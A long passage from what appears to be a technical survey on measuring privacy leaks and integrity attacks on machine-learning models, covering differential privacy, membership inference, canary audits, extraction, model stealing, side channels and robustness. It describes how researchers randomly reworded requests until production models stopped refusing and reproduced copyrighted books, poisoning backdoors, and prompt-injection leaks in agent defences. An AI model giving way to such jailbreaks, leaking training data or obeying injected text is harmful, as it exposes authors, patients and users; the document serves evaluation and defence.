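One record can make any observation at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$ for exceptions. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0, the two distributions must be identical, which is noninterference applied to training records.

A limit on membership inference follows at once. Suppose the insurer has some test for deciding whether the patient's record was in the data, and let $S$ contain every observation for which the test answers yes. If $D$ includes her record and $D'$ does not, then the left-hand probability is the test's true-positive rate and the right-hand one is its false-positive rate, so

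$$\text{true-positive rate} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

*That which we call private* (2019) states the bound in this form, and it holds for any test. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a negligible $\delta$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the insurer can detect at most about 0.27 percent of the people whose records are in the data. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981 and the bound is 298 percent, so it sets no limit. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ in the definition gives a second bound of 99.97 percent, which is hardly more useful.

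The false-positive rate has to be low because, as *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) puts it, an attacker wants to identify members of the training set reliably. If the insurer checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the data, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means that it wrongly flags 99 of the others. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can expect to flag at most three members, so a flagged person is almost certainly not in the data. With $\varepsilon = 8$, it could flag nearly all 1,000 members under the bound, and about 91 percent of the people it flagged would be in the data.

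The same guarantee also limits beliefs. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that if $\delta$ is 0, an attacker who starts with belief $\lambda$ that a record was in the data can end with a belief of at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\varepsilon + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The attacker can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts with a belief of 50 percent can reach at most 73 percent with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97 percent with $\varepsilon = 8$. An insurer whose belief rises from 10 to 90 percent has multiplied the odds by 81, which is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is below about 4.4.

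These figures are upper bounds, and a large $\varepsilon$ does not mean that any known attack reaches them. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a growing literature on the gap between worst-case guarantees and the success of known attacks. Attacks can, however, disprove a claimed guarantee. If a tester detects 5 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Measuring those two rates takes many trials, some with the record in the data and some without it.

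### Robustness also compares two runs

Wrong decisions can also be defined by comparing two runs. A model is robust on an input $x$ if its decision stays the same for every altered input $x'$ that an attacker might substitute. Goguen and Meseguer's definition, though better known as an account of secrecy, already covers this type of goal. One of their examples concerns a file's integrity. Commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with a certain user, which means nobody can use them to change what that user reads from it.

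Testing for either confidentiality or robustness involves comparing runs, so we cannot conclude from the insurer's case that comparisons matter only for leaks. To check confidentiality, a tester varies the secret and requires the attacker's view to stay the same. To check robustness, the tester varies the untrusted input and requires the decision to stay the same.

A tester can demonstrate a wrong decision with one bad run and a known right answer. Anyone who knows that Lohn's altered photograph shows a university building can see that "triceratops" is wrong, without looking at the original photograph or the label it received. A nurse who reads the message about the rash can see that it should not come first. The insurer's case can't be demonstrated this way, because 0.99 was a right answer.

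The shortcut exists because owners want correct decisions more than robust ones. An assistant that marks every message as urgent is perfectly robust, since no change of wording can alter its ranking, but seeing it mark a single message about a mild rash as urgent would show that it is useless.

Testers also cannot recognise some wrong decisions from a single output. Suppose two messages are equally urgent and hidden text in one of them makes the assistant put it first. A nurse would accept either order, so the hospital could discover that an outsider had made the choice only by removing the hidden text and running the assistant again. In general, one output is enough if it contradicts something the tester already knows, but the tester needs a second run if the only thing wrong is the outsider's influence. Testers can probably recognise most of the wrong decisions they look for from one output,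 but the distinction between failures that need one run and those that need two does not exactly match the distinction between integrity and confidentiality.

### When one output is enough, and when it misleads

Some leaks can be recognised from a single output, such as a reply to a stranger that contains a patient's ten-digit record number. A model that had never received the number would produce it by chance about once in ten billion attempts, so the tester does not need to build one for comparison. The evidence is weaker for secrets that are easier to guess. If the assistant tells a stranger that a 75-year-old patient has high blood pressure, it may have read her record or inferred this from her age.

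An output can also look like a leak when it is not one. If a stranger asks for a patient's phone number, a language model that has learned only what phone numbers look like may invent one with the right length and a local area code. A filter that searches outputs for phone numbers would report a leak, but if the number is not hers, the reply is wrong and the stranger has learned nothing about her. To score the reply correctly, the tester has to look up her real number and, if the two match, check that the stranger had not supplied it in the request.

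Tests for wrong decisions can make a similar mistake. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist prompt injection. In some of its travel tasks, an attack counts as successful if the agent's answer contains certain text. An agent that quotes a hotel review word for word can trigger this check without obeying any instructions in the review. This explains one of the two attacks counted as successful in the original tests of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it.

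### What the LLMbda calculus proves for agents

Agents add a further difficulty, because a secret may be revealed by a step that did not happen. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL. In simplified form, a program decides whether to send an email by checking a flag. The flag starts at "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it. If the balance is high, no step changes the flag, so it stays marked as public. The email goes out, and its recipient learns that the balance is high. CaMeL's monitor tracks only the steps that the program carries out, but the difference between this run and one with a low balance is what reveals the secret.

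Garby and colleagues' alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value, as well as the conversation with the language model, has a label showing whether it is secret, untrusted, both or neither. The interpreter stops a run if a choice that depends on secret data is about to change a public conversation. This enforces a condition on two runs by watching only one, but the interpreter has to be somewhat cautious. It stops a run because of what an observer could conclude by comparing it with another, even if nothing in the run itself gives a secret away.

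The main theorem applies to any observer and any two starting points that look the same to that observer. Because a language model's replies are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of everything the observer might see from each starting point. For every program in the calculus, including programs that the language model writes during the run, these probabilities can differ only because some runs never finish. The difference is measured by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a program fails to finish 2 percent of the time from one starting point and 4 percent from the other, the distance is at most 0.03, and if it always finishes, the distance is 0.

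The theorem covers both security goals. It guarantees that an observer who sees only public data sees nothing affected by secrets, and that untrusted input does not affect trusted data. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and the proofs apply to the same interpreter that calls the language model.

They still found a reason to treat the two goals differently. Useful agents sometimes must act on untrusted material, for example to tag a reply with the subject of a stranger's email. The calculus lets a program *endorse* such a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement weakens integrity but leaves secrets protected, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses.

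In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, which the agent then endorsed. The theorems allow this outcome because they don't cover whether it was wise to trust the file. Without the ability to endorse data, the agent did not fall for the same attack, but it completed fewer legitimate tasks.

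The proofs would not help against the insurer because they assume the same language model in both runs and so, like Costa and colleagues' guarantees, do not cover what the model memorised in training. They also assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program. They make an exception for runs that never finish, but whether a run finishes may itself reveal one bit of a secret. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts blocked runs from an ordinary loop outside the part it tracks, and that an attacker could use the repeated attempts to obtain a whole secret bit by bit.

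### Measures of partial leakage

Noninterference treats a rejected password guess and a stolen password file as violations of the same rule. A measure called g-leakage separates them by how much the attacker gains. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, describe it as follows. The attacker knows the probability $\pi_x$ of each possible secret $x$ and chooses a guess or action $w$, which brings a gain $g(w,x)$. Before seeing any output, the best the attacker can expect is

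$$V_{\text{before}} = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x).$$

If the system produces output $y$ with probability $C_{xy}$ when the secret is $x$, then an attacker who sees the output first can expect

$$V_{\text{after}} = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, C_{xy}\, g(w,x).$$

The leakage is either the difference between the two or their ratio. Different gain functions describe different attackers. One attacker might gain only from an exact guess, another from guessing the secret within $k$ tries, and another from a close guess, as when someone wants to know roughly where a person is.

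A single output has no g-leakage of its own, because $V_{\text{after}}$ is a sum over all outputs. A tester who doesn't know the probabilities $C_{xy}$ has to estimate $V_{\text{after}}$ from many pairs of secrets and outputs. Counting becomes inaccurate when there are many possible outputs. Romanelli and colleagues instead train a machine learning model to choose the attacker's best guess for each output, then measure its gain on fresh pairs. In their experiments, this was far more accurate than counting in such cases.

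The measured leakage depends heavily on the gain function. Suppose 10 percent of the people an insurer asks about are in the training data, and the assistant gives a high score to 40 percent of them and to 5 percent of everyone else. Before seeing any scores, an insurer who gains 1 for each correct guess and nothing otherwise would guess "not in the data" for everyone, with an expected gain of 0.9 per guess. A high score raises the chance that the person is in the data from 10 to 47 percent, but "not in the data" is still the better guess. The insurer therefore makes the same guess whatever the score, so the expected gain stays at 0.9 and the leakage is 0.

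Now suppose the insurer gains 5 by flagging someone who is in the data, loses 1 by flagging someone who is not, and gains nothing by leaving a person alone. Without the scores it would flag nobody, because flagging a person at random loses 0.4 on average. With the scores it flags everyone with a high score and expects to gain $5 \times 0.04 - 0.045 = 0.155$ per person. The assistant's outputs are the same in both calculations, so the hospital has to decide which insurer it is worried about before it can say how much the assistant leaks.

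## How models leak information and how leakage is measured

Researchers usually measure leaks by attacking a model whose secrets they already know and counting what they recover. An attacker may want to find out whether a record was in the training data, recover the data itself, copy the model or learn what another user asked. Each goal has its own tests because the goals differ in the access they require and in what counts as success.

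### Membership inference

Membership inference tells an attacker only whether a record they already have was in the model's training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes it as the most general form of data leakage. Stronger attacks recover part or all of a training record. The attacker needs the model's outputs, preferably with confidence scores, and usually some data similar to the training data.

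*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines an attack's success using a game. A referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker wins by correctly saying which it is.

A simple attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident, it was right only 48 percent of the time, because a good model has a low loss on an easy image whether or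 not it trained on that image. The attack was reliable only for the 1 percent of images with the highest losses, which were all non-members, so the attacker could be sure only that certain images had not been used for training.

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without, and notes each one's confidence $p$ in the record's correct label. The attacker then converts each confidence to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve, while raw confidences crowd together near 0 and 1. After fitting one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not, the attacker computes

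$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the converted confidence of the model under attack, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The attacker calls the record a member if $\Lambda$ is above some threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on $\phi$ finds more members at the same rate of false alarms, provided both curves are correct.

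Suppose the insurer could train reference models of the hospital's assistant. On one patient's message, the models' confidence centres on 0.99 if they trained on her record and on 0.85 if they did not. In log-odds, these values are 4.60 and 1.73. If the log-odds follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, a confidence of 0.99 from the real assistant is about 60 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. An insurer who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that her record was included would raise that to 87 percent, a leakage of 1.88 on the measure that Glukhov and colleagues propose. Another patient's message describes chest pain, and the reference models centre on 0.99 with his record and 0.985 without it. A confidence of 0.99 is then only 1.09 times as likely if his record was included, so the insurer learns almost nothing from it.

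Most of Carlini and colleagues' experiments used 256 reference models, each of which took about six minutes to train on the smaller image collections. They also tested a version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the observed confidence would be for them. An attacker can train those models once and reuse them for every new person. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, this version found at most 20 percent fewer members than the full attack.

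### Why accuracy hides the people at risk

Suppose an insurer and an employer each try to tell whose records were in a model's training data, and each is tested on 1,000 people whose records were and 1,000 whose records were not. The insurer is certain, correctly, that ten people's records were in the data, and tosses a coin for the other 1,990. On average it is right about $10 + 995 = 1{,}005$ people, an accuracy of 50.25 percent. The employer uses a different attack that is right about each person with a probability of 50.25 percent. The attacks are equally accurate, but the insurer's exposes ten people, while the employer can't be confident about anyone.

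The difference appears when the tester limits false alarms. If each attacker may wrongly flag only one of the 1,000 non-members, the insurer flags about eleven members (the ten it is certain about and one more by luck), while the employer flags about one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the insurer's true-positive rate is therefore about 1.1 percent and the employer's is about 0.1 percent.

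Carlini and colleagues use a similar pair of attacks to argue that testers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Accuracy counts a correct "no" as much as a correct "yes", although an attacker looking for patients gains little from learning who was not one. Averaging also makes a guaranteed loss of privacy for a few people look like a slight risk for everyone. The area under the curve (AUC), another common summary, has the same weakness. It is the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the insurer's would be only 0.505.

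The ranking of real attacks depended on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack was 59.4 percent accurate but found essentially no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. An attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual images, was less accurate, at 53.5 percent, but found 2.2 percent of members at that rate. LiRA was 63.8 percent accurate and found 8.4 percent. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of the same size, LiRA found 27.6 percent.

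Even these rates are averages over all members, so a patient cannot learn from them whether she is among the 8.4 percent. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* reports that attacks improve greatly when the attacker sets a separate threshold for each record. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), a tester can also use the likelihood ratios to rank records by vulnerability across repeated runs. A hospital could then examine the most vulnerable records instead of the mean.

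### Membership inference against language models

Training hundreds of reference models is practical for small image classifiers but rarely for language models. Most researchers therefore attacked language models without them. The results were often close to guessing, and the researchers could not tell whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half, so that members and non-members came from the same source. They then ran LiRA, a stronger attack, with 128 reference models.

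The attack beat guessing, though not by much under normal training conditions. For models that saw each text once, and as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters, while the largest model, with about a billion, had 0.553. Repetition had a larger effect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass through its training data to 0.797 after ten. A hospital that trains for many passes on a small set of messages should therefore expect more leakage than these one-pass results suggest.

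Hayes and colleagues chose AUC as their main measure, partly because it is easier to display than true-positive rates over a wide range. The insurer with ten certain victims would have had a lower AUC than every model they tested, so people can be at risk even when the AUC is low. More directly, they also report that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA most strongly classed as members for the 140-million-parameter model were members, compared with about 500 for a random choice. An attacker who trusted those classifications would have been wrong 29 percent of the time. That error rate is weak evidence against a large group of certain victims, but it provides little evidence about a small group among some seven million training texts.

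### Canaries and audits from one training run

The hospital has an advantage over any outside attacker because it decides which records go into training. It can insert test records, called canaries, and check whether an attack detects them. Auditors use canaries to test claims of differential privacy, which traditionally requires hundreds of training runs.

In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) replace the many runs with many canaries. The auditor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include each canary, trains the model once, and scores each canary, for example by the model's loss. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring were not, and makes no guess about the rest. Because each canary had an even chance of being included, the limit that differential privacy puts on an attacker's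 belief also limits each guess. With a negligible $\delta$, the probability that a guess is right is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or 73.1 percent for $\varepsilon = 1$. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given threshold than if each guess were an independent toss of a coin with that bias. With 1,000 guesses, the auditor should expect at most 731 to be right and can be 95 percent confident of fewer than about 770. If 800 are right, the auditor can reject the claim that $\varepsilon = 1$ and conclude, with the same confidence, that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.16.

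The main experiment was an audit of an image classifier trained with a standard method that limits each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. The proof for that method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. The auditor could see the model's parameters throughout training. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. The true value could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4, because a weak audit can find little leakage even in a leaky model.

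An audit can also detect programming errors. *UniAud* (2025) explains that private training depends on random sampling of records, limits on each record's influence and added noise, and that a mistake in any of these can increase the risk of a leak. An accuracy test is unlikely to find such a mistake. If a developer forgets to add the noise, for example, the model will probably score higher on the test.

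Audits from one run also have limits. Even if all 1,000 guesses were right, the auditor could conclude only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 5.8, so proving a larger leak takes more canaries. *UniAud* reports that such audits are much less sensitive when the auditor cannot see inside the model, and may understate the risk. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a bit sent through a noisy channel and works out when one training run can give a useful answer. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that auditors using one run can't rely on attacks such as LiRA, because the reference models take extra training runs.

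The choice of canaries also affects what an audit measures. Auditors often design canaries to be easy to detect, sometimes using the kind of examples used in poisoning attacks. Such canaries suit a test of differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every record, but they may overstate the risk to a typical patient.

### Recovering training data

Training-data extraction gives the attacker text that they did not have before. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and gives the model the first 50. The extraction succeeds if the model reproduces the remaining 50 tokens (about 38 words) exactly.

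A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attacker who fails once can try again. If the model produces the right continuation with probability $q$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Hayes and colleagues used this measure on the 1,000 texts that LiRA had ranked highest. Extracting even the easiest member would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, so $q$ was about one in 100,000. LiRA had correctly identified 713 members, yet practically none of their text was recoverable. This is one result from a fairly small model, but it shows that a hospital could fail to extract a single patient's message from its assistant and still be exposed to the insurer.

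Larger models have memorised far more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined models whose parameters anyone can download. Models in Meta's Llama 3 family had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers had estimated in the worst case. The researchers could reconstruct a heavily memorised book by giving the model a short opening passage and letting it continue from its own output.

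Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers altered the request at random until the model complied. They measured success as the share of the book's length reproduced in passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

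| Model | Altered requests | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | 119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | 2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | 1.37 |

This was an extreme case. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them in copyright. They used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. The models are also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025, though the method still worked on some of the systems in December.

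Compliance is a poor measure of leakage. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 complied and wrote a scene with the right characters and events, but not in the book's wording, and it scored 0 percent. A tester who recorded only whether the model complied with a forbidden request would have counted this as a success.

A match between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence of memorisation when the text is predictable. A model can correctly continue a list of months or a standard legal notice without having memorised any particular document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compared training text with similar text from outside the training data and found a case in which models reproduced both at the same rate. It proposes using the outside text to set a threshold, so that a passage counts as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability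 than general predictability would explain.

As a simpler comparison, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue it, but they couldn't continue *The Duchess War* either, even though that book was in the same widely circulated collection as the others. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show whether a text was absent from the training data or just hard to recover.

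Later training can also make a model reproduce memorised text that it previously withheld. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all refused to give long excerpts from copyrighted books. The researchers trained the models further on other books, in some experiments only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and then tested them with plot summaries from 81 books by 47 authors. They report that this training activated word-for-word recall. The text had remained in the models' parameters even while they refused to give it out.

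### Copying part of a model

In model extraction, the secret is the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, gave an early demonstration on commercial language models. The attacker had only ordinary paid access and learned the model's last layer. A language model's last step multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers, $s$, by a matrix $W$ to give a score to every token in its vocabulary:

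$$z = Ws.$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. If a model has 50,000 tokens and $h$ is 1,024, each answer comes with 50,000 scores, but however many answers the attacker collects, the lists of scores vary in only 1,024 independent directions. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, counts those directions and so reveals $h$. It also reveals $W$, except for a choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $G$,

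$$Ws = (WG)(G^{-1}s),$$

so the attacker cannot tell $W$ from $WG$.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered the whole final projection matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars, and found that their hidden dimensions $h$ were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found $h$ for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars. A success rate does not suit such a result, because the attacker either has the right number or does not. More useful measures are how much of the model the number describes and how much it cost to obtain.

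These models are now part of the field's history. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), explains the 2024 attack geometrically and looks one layer deeper. If the layer just before the last one is narrower, the count of directions overstates how much information gets through. Measuring the number of dimensions in which the internal states vary reveals the narrower layer, but that is still a small part of a model. The attack also depends on token scores, which an attacker may not be able to get. Ahmed and colleagues had none when they tested their four production models a year and a half later.

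### Packet sizes and response times

A side channel reveals information through some physical or technical trace of a system's work, such as the time it takes, instead of through its answers. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe one that affects chat services. The attacker can watch a user's internet traffic, as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi can, but cannot decrypt it. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size, because

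$$\text{size of encrypted piece} = \text{size of original} + \text{constant}.$$

The pattern of sizes and delays can reveal the topic of the conversation.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft chose the legality of money laundering as their sensitive topic. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it, then sent each version to a chat service 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic alone and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. They did this for 28 models from several companies. Their main score is precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker finds). It was above 97 percent for 17 models and 71 percent for the least exposed model.

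Any given topic is rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could find 20 percent of the target conversations with 100 percent precision, though they acknowledge that this figure needs caution. At 50 percent recall, the projected precision for four of those models drops to 10.5 percent, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. If the tests used about that many unrelated conversations, even a test with no false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who found 20 percent of the target conversations would be right about only 1.5 percent of the people flagged. The experiment shows convincingly that the traffic reveals the topic, but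 it is too small to show that anyone could use this for mass surveillance without many false accusations.

Every answer in the experiment could have been correct, and the attacker never saw any of them. The attack also falls outside Villa and colleagues' predicate, which takes the prompt, the context and the result as inputs. Two answers with the same words count as the same result, even if the packets carrying one of them revealed its topic.

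The remedies are also unrelated to the quality of the answers. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random-length text that users don't see to each piece. On one model this reduced the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, probably because delays and overall size still carry information. Sending several tokens at a time or adding fake packets reduced the leak but did not remove it. Mistral and xAI made fixes in 2025 too, while some other companies declined or did not reply.

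McDonald and Bar Or also review earlier side channels in language models. Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes and used another language model to reconstruct plausible sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that the total response time can reveal which language a user is translating into, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages. Zheng and colleagues describe an attacker who shares a server with other users and sends guesses at their questions. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone has recently asked something similar and the server has stored part of the computation.

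### When leakage figures mislead

Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference against language models, well above what Hayes and colleagues found with a stronger attack. Those studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. As Hayes and colleagues explain, texts from different periods also differ in ways other than membership. If the hospital tested an attack on old messages from its training data and new ones from this year, the attack could separate them by the name of a clinic that opened in January, and it would then score high even if the model leaked nothing. When researchers draw both groups from the same source, such attacks often barely beat guessing.

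Weak attacks can also make a leaky model look safe. Carlini and colleagues warned that training methods might have gained a reputation for privacy because researchers had tested them with poor attacks. Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. When they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered text that the original method had missed. The 4 percent in their main results therefore measures how much text one method recovered, and the model may have memorised much more.

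Chance also affects the results for individual people. When Hayes and colleagues repeated training with the same data in a different order, many texts that had appeared to be members of the training set no longer did. A hospital that tested one trained model and found that the attack missed a patient's record could not promise her that the attack would also miss it in the next version.

Ordinary performance tests avoid these difficulties and can give developers some indication of leakage. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data, and proposes using the ratio to monitor risk without the computation needed to run an attack. But Carlini and colleagues found that a related measure, the gap between training and test accuracy, can mislead.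 Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers both fitted their training data perfectly, and correctly classified 90 and 65 percent of new images respectively. The ImageNet model's larger gap correctly predicted that it would be easier to attack on average, but at very low false-positive rates the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack. A hospital could use the loss ratio to decide when to run a proper attack, but the ratio is not a safe substitute for one if the aim is to protect the few patients most at risk.

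## How models are made to decide wrongly and how that is measured

To show that a model decided wrongly, a tester needs to know the right decision, and where that comes from depends on the attack. For an adversarial example, it is the input's true label. For a poisoned model, it is how the model behaves without the attacker's trigger, and for prompt injection, it is what the user asked for. NIST lists all three attacks as integrity violations. Its list for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) also puts poisoning and prompt injection under privacy, because attackers can use either to obtain data.

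### Labels, triggers and requests

When the man with the rash reworded his message, he could also have changed the facts in it, so a tester needs a nurse to rate the new message to find out whether he fooled the assistant. If he had added that his throat was swelling, a higher ranking would have been correct. Researchers who work with images usually avoid this problem by allowing only changes too small to alter what a person sees, for instance by capping how much each colour value may change. The original label then still applies, so they can check thousands of altered images without asking anyone to rate them again. Text has no equally convenient limit, because even adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

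Poisoning can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Suppose someone slipped examples into the hospital's training data that taught the assistant to put any message containing a certain phrase at the top of its ranking. The tester has to compare the rankings with and without the phrase, as with hidden text that determines which of two equally urgent messages comes first.

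With prompt injection, the action may look harmless. An agent that books the most expensive hotel in Paris has failed if the instruction came from a web page, but not if the user wanted that hotel. Jailbreaks need a different standard because the attacker is the user, so a model that complies is doing what the user asked. The tester has to judge the answer by the owner's rules about what the model may produce.

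### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model is right. Robust accuracy is the share on which it is still right after an attacker replaces every input with the worst allowed variant. Write $A(x)$ for the allowed variants of $x$, including $x$ itself. For $n$ test inputs with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(x') = y_i\big],$$

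where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. One bad variant is enough to reduce an input's score to 0. Suppose the assistant ranks 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly as sent, but for 350 of those some allowed rewording produces a wrong ranking. Its accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 60 percent.

The formula takes the worst case over wordings but averages over messages, whereas a good test of membership inference measures the risk to the people most exposed. Averaging is less misleading here, because a robust accuracy of 99 percent on 1,000 messages always means that an attacker can get exactly ten of them misranked, while a membership attack with an accuracy of 50.25 percent may identify ten people with certainty or none. Wrong rankings also add up over a working day, so a hospital has good reason to count them. However, the average does not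 show whether the ten messages are about rashes or chest pain. It also understates the risk if attackers can choose what to send, because an attacker who wants any wrong ranking needs only one of the ten.

For most models nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly by trying every variant. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move up to eight steps in either direction, the number of variants has almost 3,800 digits. Testers therefore run an attack that searches for a bad variant. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so

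$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \text{accuracy under any particular attack}.$$

If a tester tried 50 rewordings of each message and found errors in only 100 of the 950, the hospital would see 85 percent instead of the true 60 percent.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers on adversarial examples learned from a long series of failed defences how misleading a weak attack can be. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that versions of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences. They cite a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues on defences that obscure a model's gradients. A gradient indicates which small changes to an input would raise the loss fastest, and many attacks on image classifiers follow it. Obscuring the gradient can stop those attacks without removing any of the input variants that fool the model,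 so an attacker who finds those variants another way still succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues list similar failures among defences against poisoning and membership inference, so tests for leaks and tests for wrong decisions both need adaptive attacks. They argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they moved on to language models, where most test defences on a fixed collection of old attacks or with generic attacks not adapted to the defence.

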